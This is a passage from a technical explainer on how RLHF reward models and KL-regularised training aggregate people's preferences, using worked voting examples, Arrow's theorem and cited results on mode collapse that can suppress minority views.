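| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0 | 0.8 |
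| B | 0 | 1 | 40% | −0.27 | 0.4 |

The rewards follow from the proof. By symmetry, C scores 0, and A and B score t and −t. A's predicted win rates, σ(t) against C and σ(2t) against B, must add up to 1.2 because A wins 60 per cent of the time against each. This gives t = 0.27. The model then predicts that A wins 57 per cent of the time against C, about three points too low, and 63 per cent against B, about three points too high.

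The reward model puts A first, although C has the highest average welfare and gives the minority 0.8 instead of nothing. C loses because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda score averages each person's ranking of an answer, not the value they place on it. Everybody ranks C second out of three, so it scores halfway between best and worst, even though everybody values it nearly as much as their favourite.

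This seems odd, because Borda's rule has a reputation for favouring compromise. Halpern and colleagues say it ranks answers that many people find acceptable above answers with narrower but stronger support, and that critics think this produces bland winners. An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows this tendency. Sixty per cent of people value answer D at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value E at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values F at 2.

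| Answer | Comparisons won | Average welfare | Lowest value to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 6 | 0 |
| E | 65% | 2.8 | 1 |
| F | 25% | 2 | 2 |

D beats each of the others by 60 to 40, which makes it the Condorcet winner (the answer that wins every pairwise majority vote). E still comes first under Borda's rule, because it beats F by 90 to 10. E gives less than half the average welfare that D would, but it leaves nobody with nothing. Borda's rule overrode the minority in the first example and protected it in the second because of how people ranked the other answers, not because the rule is designed to protect minorities.

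If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, every P(A, B) becomes 1 or 0. The share of comparisons an answer wins then becomes the share of other answers it beats in a majority vote. Ranking answers this way is the Copeland rule. It puts D first in the second example, which raises average welfare, but doesn't change the order in the first, where A beats both other answers.

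The majority vote does change the size of the rewards in the first example. It removes the preferences of forty per cent of the raters, leaving the same dataset as if all the raters had preferred A to C and C to B. Nothing in the data pulls the scores together any more, so the gap between A and C keeps growing past 0.27 until a penalty or the end of training stops it.

A developer could instead train a model to predict P(A, B) and pick a voting rule afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this works for Borda and Copeland. It doesn't work for a rule that counts only first choices, because pooled pairwise votes don't reveal anyone's full ranking.

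### What comparisons leave out

If the value of C in the first example drops from 0.8 to 0.5 for everybody, nobody's choices change, so the dataset and the fitted rewards stay the same. But C's average welfare is now 0.5, which makes A the best answer at 0.6, so the reward model that was wrong before is now right.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only pooled comparisons can avoid this, however many comparisons there are. Their proof compares two populations judging answers A and B. In the first, half the people value B above A by 3, and half value A above B by 1. In the second, half value B above A by 1, and half value A above B by 3. Both populations split 50 to 50 on which answer is better, so any fixed method gives both the same scores. But B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, so the scores are wrong for at least one of them.

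It might help if people chose with some randomness, since a person who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B. With a single rater it does help, because enough repeated choices reveal how much that person prefers A. With a mixed population, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, trace the difficulty to the curve of the logistic function. Suppose the chance of choosing A were a straight line,

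½ + k × (value of A − value of B),

where k is the same for everyone. A's share of the vote would then be ½ + k × the average difference in value, and comparisons would reveal which answer has the higher average welfare. Because the logistic function flattens large differences, they don't.

Two people will together choose A over B 75 per cent of the time if each values A above B by 1.1, or if one is indifferent and the other values A above B by 1,000. The average difference is 1.1 in the first case and 500 in the second. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with two people, two answers and unlimited data, every method's estimate can be arbitrarily far from the true average. Gölz and colleagues show that the resulting loss of welfare has a limit if all values lie between 0 and 1, and that this limit depends on how strongly differences in value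 affect people's choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model does rank answers by average welfare if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. Careless mistakes may well meet this condition, but value conflicts often don't. In the first example, everyone has the same opinion of C, while A and B split the population. The standard method is therefore most trustworthy when disagreement is mostly error, and least so when some answers are polarising and others are not.

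In principle, asking people to rate answers with numbers would avoid the problem. Fitting a score to the ratings by least squares recovers the average rating, so the 0.8 for C would count in full. But this needs a scale that means the same to everyone, and it rewards exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparisons limit how much one person can gain by exaggerating, because they don't record how strongly anyone prefers an answer.

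### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores also depend on which answers are compared. Suppose the language model that writes the answers produces two paraphrases of D, and people are indifferent between D and these copies. D now wins 50 per cent of its comparisons with each copy and 60 per cent with each of E and F, for an average of 55 per cent. E wins 40 per cent against each of the three versions of D and 90 per cent against F, for an average of 52.5 per cent. D therefore overtakes E even though nobody's preferences have changed.

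Near-copies of answers are likely to come up in practice because language models tend to answer alike. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if, when a near-copy of an answer is added, the copy gets nearly the same reward as the original and the other rewards barely change. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model fails this test.

Their repair gives less weight to answers from crowded regions. Imagine all possible answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. The weight w(A) is the share of the space that lies closer to A than to any other answer on the list, and each comparison between A and B counts

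w(A) × w(B)

times in the loss. If D, E and F originally had a third of the space each, D and its two copies would now have about a ninth each. Together they would count as much as D did alone, and E would lead again.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that this version is robust. They also compared it with the standard one on answers to a single prompt, using language models to label two sets of comparisons, one with extra near-copies. The near-copies changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. Because the test used no human raters, it supports the mathematics but provides little evidence of how much near-copies distort real datasets.

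The repair also requires deciding which answers count as similar. "Exempt disabled drivers" and "exempt delivery vans" differ by two words, and a standard measure of distance between texts may treat them as near-copies, though a delivery driver would not. The guarantee assumes that people value nearby answers nearly equally. This assumption is most likely to fail for a minority to whom a small difference in wording matters a lot.

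### When the fit reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda result does guarantee that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets a higher reward than B. Anyone who ranks B above a third answer also ranks A above it, so A does at least as well as B against every other answer, and A beats B directly.

This guarantee depends on the reward model setting every score separately. Real reward models can't, because they must score answers that nobody has compared. In the simplest kind, a frozen language model turns each answer into a list of features, and training only chooses a weight for each feature, so changing one weight changes the scores of many answers. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that the best fit of such a linear reward model can rank B above A even though every rater prefers A. Their proof covers Bradley–Terry and a wide family of other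 loss functions, and it holds even when the developer knows every rater's complete ranking.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why with a case that needs only one rater. In a numerical version of that case, answers have two features, detail and politeness, and the rater's value for an answer is 0.5 × detail + politeness. The reward model also uses a weight for each feature, but the squares of its two weights must add up to 1.

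| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Value to the rater | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| J | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.998 and politeness a weight of 0.055. The rater prefers J to H, but the reward model scores H higher. To rank them correctly, the model would need to weight politeness more than detail, which would shrink G's lead in the other two comparisons. G differs a lot from the alternatives in those comparisons, while J and H differ very little, so the change would make the overall fit worse.

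Most training doesn't limit the weights so strictly, but disagreement among raters has a similar effect. If some people choose A over B and others choose B over A, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, because the model then assigns a very low probability to some raters' choices. This keeps the weights small, so the model mainly fits the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences in features.

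Making the reward model more flexible doesn't fully solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reversal can still happen with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width. For linear rewards, they recover the guarantee in an idealised setting where the feature differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Choosing which answers to compare is therefore part of the solution.

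Ge and colleagues change the voting rule instead. Their method considers only the answers that some linear reward could rank first without reversing a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one that wins the most majority votes against other answers. It fills each later place in the same way. They also prove that every linear rule using only the direction of each majority vote can reverse a unanimous preference, so the unanimity condition has to be explicit. The method runs in a reasonable time, but it produces only a ranking, and PPO also needs the sizes of the reward gaps between answers. Ge and colleagues present their results as theory and don't claim to outperform existing RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing such conditions on a linear reward.

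These theorems show that reversals are possible but don't show that they are common. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, and they apply the result mainly to methods where a few written principles take the place of voters. For minorities, the mechanism is probably more important than the theorem. If a small community cares about a feature that rarely differs between the sampled answers, learning that feature does little to reduce the training loss of a reward model with limited capacity. The model can then score answers against the community's view even on prompts where nobody else objects to it.

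### Hidden context, and predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention the grants, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but may leave poorer students unaware of how to pay for university.

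Their response, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under

P(a person prefers A to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread here isn't uncertainty from a shortage of data. It remains even with unlimited comparisons, because it stands for disagreement.

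To test this, the team used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The objective was the hidden context. At first the reward models could infer it from the prompts, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original raters, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time.

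They then fine-tuned reward models from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 187 jailbreak prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched human raters' choices of the more helpful of two ordinary answers. The "cautious" versions score an answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted range instead of its mean.

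| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

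The improvement came from the cautious scoring. Both versions did worse than the standard model when they used the mean, so the predicted ranges didn't help on their own. In the version with ten scores, cautious scoring cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and left agreement on helpfulness unchanged. Compared with the standard model trained on both sets of labels, this version made a little over half as many harmful choices, and its agreement on helpfulness was two percentage points lower.

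The method also detected the conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated what share of the total variation in scores came from differences between answers, rather than from the spread within each answer. In the mean-and-spread version, this share was 89 per cent with helpfulness labels and 77 per cent with harmlessness labels, but only 53 per cent when the two were mixed. The version with ten scores showed the same pattern, with 63, 53 and 41 per cent. A developer could use this share as a warning that one score is hiding a disagreement, without knowing what the disagreement is about.

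The experiment provides limited evidence about minorities. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions, not between groups of people, and a language model produced half of the labels. The team tested which responses the reward models scored higher but did not use the reward models to train a chatbot. The models date from 2023.

The method is also limited by its use of pooled comparisons. Lowering C from 0.8 to 0.5 doesn't change the data, so the predicted ranges stay the same. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as independent, although the same person judges both. It can therefore show that people disagree about A and about B, but not that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. Cautious scoring also marks down any answer that a few people hate. This protects a minority from answers it finds intolerable, but it can also suppress an answer that the minority badly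 needs and others object to.

Later work has mostly tried to recover the hidden context instead of summarising it as a spread. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, aim to capture differences between individual users. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting comparisons among three answers instead of two. The MaxMin-RLHF paper, which trains a reward for each group, also proves its own impossibility result about single rewards.

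### Does Arrow's theorem rule out RLHF for everyone?

Some researchers make the much broader claim that the mathematics of voting makes it impossible to align a model with everyone through RLHF. They usually cite a 2023 paper by Abhilash Mishra, *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. The claim relies on Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from around 1950, about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that if people may hold any rankings at all, no such rule can meet all four of the following conditions.

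| Condition | What it requires | Does an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C | Yes, because scores are numbers |
| Pareto efficiency | If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B | Yes, though a restricted reward model can fail |
| Non-dictatorship | No single person's ranking always decides the result | Yes |
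| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two | No |

The example with D, E and F violates independence. If D and E are the only answers, D wins by 60 to 40. Adding F puts E ahead, although nobody's opinion of D or E has changed. So when raters always choose the answer they prefer from a fixed list, Arrow's theorem does apply to the ranking that the reward model learns, and independence is the condition that RLHF violates. Whoever generates the answers therefore has some influence over which one wins.

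RLHF for everyone may still be possible, because several of the theorem's assumptions don't have to hold for a language model. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. If people can state how much they value each answer on a common scale, then ranking answers by average value meets all four conditions, but establishing that scale is difficult. When people's comparisons are partly random, the vote shares carry some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, but not enough to recover the averages.

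The theorem also requires a single collective ranking. A policy assigns probabilities to answers and can vary its response with what users say about themselves. A model that gives each answer as often as people favour it, or that lays out several positions in one reply, doesn't need to rank them.

People's preferences may also be less varied than Arrow assumes. If people are voting on what share of a city's streets to close to cars, and everyone prefers shares closer to their own ideal, majority votes never form a cycle. The median person's ideal beats every other proposal, and majority voting meets all four conditions, at least with an odd number of people. Most answers from a language model differ in too many ways for this to work, but some contested questions may be simple enough. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that elections have a fixed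 list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible answers form a vast, structured space, and the model itself changes as data comes in.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that Arrow's conditions don't transfer directly, but uses the theorem to motivate the weaker claim that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values. This claim holds because Borda, Copeland and average welfare can each pick a different answer given the same population's preferences, so a developer who uses one of them favours some values over others.

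Gârbacea's suggestion that pooling preferences also produces a middle position that satisfies nobody is less well supported. In the 60/40 example, the reward model ranks the majority's favourite first, although the middle position would have satisfied nearly everyone. The obstacle to choosing the middle position is that the comparisons can't show whether people value it at 0.8 or at 0.5. Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent a developer from choosing it.

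## How PPO can turn a small majority into a dominant answer

In the 60/40 example, the reward model scored the majority's answer 0.27 above the compromise and 0.54 above the minority's favourite. PPO maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty, and at the penalty strengths developers commonly use, the policy that maximises this can give nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring answer. The gaps in score would do little harm if the policy spread its answers in similar proportions.

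### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving answer y, and ref(y) for the reference policy's. PPO's objective is

sum over all y of π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / ref(y))].

The policy that makes this as large as possible is

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / ref(y)) + β × log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels ref(y) and leaves

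β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z. If A and B are the only answers, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the vote odds, so

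final odds = reference odds × (vote odds)^(1/β).

The table shows the share that the majority's answer gets when the reference policy gives both answers half the time.

| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 88% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the policy gives each answer as often as voters chose it. At β = 0.1, it raises the vote odds to the tenth power, so B appears in 0.02 per cent of replies even though 30 per cent of voters wanted it.

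The KL penalty does so little here because it is small compared with the reward gained by dropping the minority answer. Moving from an even split to always answering A has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.02, this produces a penalty of 0.014 points of reward. After a 60/40 vote for A, always giving A raises the expected reward by 0.203, about fifteen times the penalty.

A large β doesn't guarantee answers in proportion to people's preferences either, because it preserves whatever the reference policy already favoured. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A and 30 per cent prefer B, but the reference policy gives A only 10 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the trained policy gives A about 21 per cent of the time. If the reference policy gives A 90 per cent of the time instead, the trained policy gives B only 4.5 per cent of the time.

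The same formula applies to the three answers, whose rewards are 0.27, 0 and −0.27. If the reference policy makes them equally likely and β = 0.1, the majority's answer gets a probability of about 93 per cent, the compromise 6 per cent and the minority's answer 0.4 per cent. The majority's average value rises from 0.6 to 0.98, while the minority's falls from 0.6 to 0.05. Average welfare across the population rises from 0.60 to 0.61, so nearly all of the majority's gain comes at the minority's expense.

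### β and reward scales in published runs

InstructGPT's β of 0.02 was typical. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range for RLHF as 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the vote odds to a power between 10 and 100. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value in reinforcement learning for language models more generally. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

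Some early RLHF work adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a chosen budget. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers have since returned to a small fixed β, or to no KL term at all in many recipes for training reasoning. A budget wouldn't necessarily protect a minority view. It has to cover every change in style and wording across an answer, so it could easily be large enough to also allow the 0.69 nats needed to drop one of two equally likely opinions.

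The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on π* as dividing β by ten. In a chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, the average reward-model score rose from 10.9 before training to 15.6 after training with a standard method. On a scale like that, one-point gaps are probably common, and at β = 0.1 each one multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The table above therefore applies to runs that leave the fitted Bradley–Terry scores unscaled.

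People can also word the same opinion in many ways. If every wording of an opinion got the same score, the odds rule would hold for opinions as well as for single answers, with the reference probabilities of all the wordings added together. In practice, scores differ between wordings, and the exponential increases the probability of the highest-scoring ones most. The policy then narrows to the majority's view and to the best-scoring wordings of that view.

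### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards the minority's preference. Some earlier researchers blamed the reward model for this kind of bias, arguing that one score can't express many people's values or that the model overfits when it has too little data. Xiao and colleagues show that the problem would remain even if the reward model predicted every vote share perfectly. The formula for π* would still contain β and the reference policy, so with two answers, π* is certain to match the vote shares only when β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability.

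Their main concern is a lopsided reference policy rather than a small β. They drew random pairs of responses from their models and calculated how the reference policy divided probability between the two responses in each pair. The split was very often close to 0/100, while the reward model's predicted preferences on the same pairs were much more even. Length may be one reason. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses.

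Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and the new objective is

expected value of r(y) − log π(y).

The derivation above works here too, with the reference policy removed and β equal to 1. The best policy gives each answer probability

exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all answers).

Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. If people vote 60/40 between two answers, the policy gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. They prove that no other regulariser achieves this, except those that add terms with no effect on the solution.

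With more than two answers, the policy matches the reward model's scores, which may differ from what people would choose. In the three-answer example, it would give the majority's answer 43 per cent of the time, the compromise 33 per cent and the minority's answer 25 per cent. Nobody ranked the compromise first, so a model standing in for survey respondents should give these answers 60, 0 and 40 per cent of the time. The compromise serves both groups well, but preference matching includes it because of its average score, and would do the same if everyone valued it at only 0.5.

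The entropy bonus produces gibberish when applied directly to language, because almost every possible string of tokens is meaningless and a policy can gain entropy by spreading its probability over these strings. In the language model OPT-1.3B, the bonus raised perplexity from about 7 to 2,344. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is on average, so high values usually indicate poor text. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a cut-off, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

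They tested this conditional version with PPO on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and measured the KL divergence between the relative probabilities that the trained model and the reward model gave them. The table shows the results behind their headline figures, using the best cut-off for each model.

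| Model | Training | Divergence from reward model | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by about 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT, though at different values of β. With Llama at β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, it fell by 13 per cent at best, from 1.53 to 1.33.

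The experiments are weak evidence that minority views survived. Entropy fell, although the method is supposed to spread probability more widely, and responses became about twice as long. The experiments also compare the trained model with the reward model, not with people. Xiao and colleagues treat the reward model's scores divided by β as the rewards to match. If their divergence uses those rescaled scores, as their definitions imply, then at β = 0.1 a model would count as matching a 60/40 vote perfectly if it gave the majority answer 98% of the time. The mathematical result doesn't depend on any of this, but it guarantees only that the best policy matches, not that training finds it.

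### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the same formula. Maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the distance to π*, so a policy that ends up with one answer may have been optimised correctly. More data, computing power or a better optimiser would only bring it closer to a target that already has one peak. In the 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they add that this holds for any optimisation algorithm.

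They identify two common ways this happens. One is a small β combined with unequal rewards, as in the examples above. The other occurs when two good answers have equal rewards but the reference policy rarely gives one of them. Equal rewards leave the reference odds unchanged at every β, so if the reference policy gives one answer 99 times as often as the other, π* does too. A minority view that was rare in the model's earlier training therefore stays rare even if raters learn to like it as much as the common one.

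For answers that differ in both respects, β determines which one wins. Two answers are equally likely under π* when

r(B) − r(A) = β × (log ref(A) − log ref(B)).

In one small simulation, the reference policy's favoured answer had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer answer had a reward of 1. The equation predicted that the preference would switch to the rarer answer at β = 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

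Other researchers have suggested changing the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" version averages the log-ratio of probabilities over the trained policy's answers, while the "forward" version averages it over the reference policy's. Textbooks associate reverse KL with settling on one peak and forward KL with covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting a simple curve, such as a bell curve, to a distribution with several peaks. A large language model can represent several peaks at once, so minimising either divergence could reproduce the target, and the target's shape matters more than the direction of the KL.

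Using forward KL as the penalty also changes the target, to

π(y) = β × ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the 60/40 vote with an even reference policy, this gives the minority's answer 10.8 per cent at β = 0.1, compared with 1.7 per cent under reverse KL. At β = 0.02 it gives 2.4 per cent, compared with about one reply in 640 million. Forward KL is thus much gentler in this case. It still over-represents the majority, though, and the minority's share still shrinks to nothing as β does. It doesn't help with equal rewards either, because the reference odds again stay the same. Xiao and colleagues similarly prove that their bias remains under a broad family of alternatives to KL called f-divergences.

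*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) still attributes the loss of diversity to reverse KL. However, its derivation treats GRPO as having no entropy bonus, which makes the target the single highest-reward answer, and matching that target in either KL direction would produce a single answer. The paper's own method gives the policy a new target within each group of sampled answers, with higher probabilities for answers with higher rewards. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, it scored 43.9 per cent for solution quality, against GRPO's 40.1. This suggests that the method explores better, but because it changes both the target and the KL direction, the experiment can't separate their effects.

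Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty causes or prevents collapse. Slocum and colleagues say it causes collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's own probability of producing that outcome, so that final probabilities are proportional to rewards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty rules out collapse, because π* gives every answer a positive probability if the reference policy does. All three accounts are consistent with the same formula. A probability of one in 640 million is positive, but people who want that answer are unlikely to see it.

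GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the rewards, a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the algorithm picks the one that the reference policy gives most often, called the anchor z. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β × (log ref(z) − log ref(y)),

while answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. The adjustment exactly offsets the differences in reward and reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely under the new target.

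To test this, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both equally. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two in nearly equal proportions. They also trained a chat model on real user prompts and counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave. The untrained model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96, and MARA 4.14 with reverse KL or 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, and only MARA with forward KL differed from the untrained model by more than that. Every method scored below the untrained model on a separate measure of diversity in meaning.

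MARA protects a minority only if the minority's answer passes the threshold. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0 would give the majority's answer and the compromise roughly half the probability each. The minority's average value would rise from 0.05 to about 0.4, but its favourite answer, with a reward of −0.27, would still get no more than about 3 per cent. Because the threshold relies on the pooled scores, MARA can spread probability among answers that did well overall but can't identify one that a small group badly needs.

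### What PPO adds

The formula for π* gives the policy that training would reach with perfect optimisation and unlimited samples. An actual PPO run can stop well before reaching that policy, or end with a different one.

Early stopping helps the minority. In the small example with a 60/40 vote and β = 0.02, the majority's answer could reach 86 per cent after three rounds, whereas the target is effectively 100. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI has used early stopping, and note that it reduces the bias without removing it. How much of a minority view remains then depends on when training stops. Developers usually choose that point by overall quality, which may not track minority views at all.

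Clipping slows training, but it lets common answers gain more probability than rare ones. If a good answer can gain at most a fifth of its current probability in a round, one at 50 per cent can gain 10 percentage points, while one at 1 per cent can gain only 0.2. The lower limit has the opposite effect because it slows the decline of answers that PPO is making less likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper limit reduces a policy's entropy and the lower limit increases it. The effect appeared with true rewards on one model and with random rewards on another. Random rewards contain nothing to learn, so the change in that test must have come from the algorithm. Developers can set the two limits separately to keep entropy up, though entropy across tokens may reflect varied wording more than varied opinions.

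PPO also learns only from answers that the policy generates. InstructGPT's training averaged about eight answers per prompt. If the policy gives a minority answer 1 per cent of the time, there is a 92 per cent chance that none of eight samples contains it. The reward model then never scores that answer on that prompt, even if the score would have been high. The KL penalty has the same weakness. It gives a bonus to an answer that has become rarer than it was under the reference policy, but only when the policy generates that answer.

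Sampling can even separate two answers that earn equal rewards. When both are correct and the alternatives are wrong, every sampled correct answer becomes more likely. The more common one is sampled more often, so its probability grows faster, which makes it more common still. The KL penalty eventually pulls the two back towards their reference odds, but a weak penalty may act too slowly to matter. This feedback may explain why, in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with 1 and 2, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the untrained model, but some settled on 2. The theory for equal rewards predicts reference odds in every run, so the target alone can't account for the difference between runs.

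Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the policy explored every answer and the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. If several answers tie for the highest score, the objective doesn't favour any particular split between them, so the final split depends on chance and the course of training.

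A run can also lack an effective KL penalty even when its settings include one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of estimating the KL divergence and adding it to training. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of each sampled token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference model. PPO for RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, which with this estimate changes the policy in the right direction on average, as long as the samples come from the current policy. If the same estimate is added directly to the loss instead, its effect on the update averages to zero. A developer who does this could set β to 0.1 and see a sensible KL figure, but get the same average update as with no penalty.

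In Shah and colleagues' tests, this mistake made several training runs unstable. Their models were learning mathematics, so the tests don't measure the effect on minority views.

### Why DPO and GRPO don't restore minority views

DPO needs neither a reward model nor new samples from the policy. It minimises the average, over the recorded comparisons, of

−log σ(β × log(π(winner) / ref(winner)) − β × log(π(loser) / ref(loser))).

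This is the reward model's loss with β × log(π / ref) in place of the score. For two answers with plenty of votes, the loss is lowest when the difference between these implied scores equals the logarithm of the vote odds. Solving for the policy's odds gives

reference odds × (vote odds)^(1/β),

which is PPO's target again. Slocum and colleagues prove the result for both methods at once, and their example of an 80/20 vote becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001 at β = 0.1 under either.

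DPO avoids PPO's problem of never sampling a rare answer, since every answer in the dataset contributes to training. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implied scores are poorly calibrated for answers that are very unlikely under the reference policy, which may well include answers expressing unusual views. Sparse labels are also a problem, because if each pair of answers has only one rater, every pair looks unanimous. A flexible policy can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the winner's and loser's implied scores, and β no longer limits how far it goes.

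GRPO, which compares answers within a group, calculates each answer's advantage as

(reward − group average) / standard deviation within the group.

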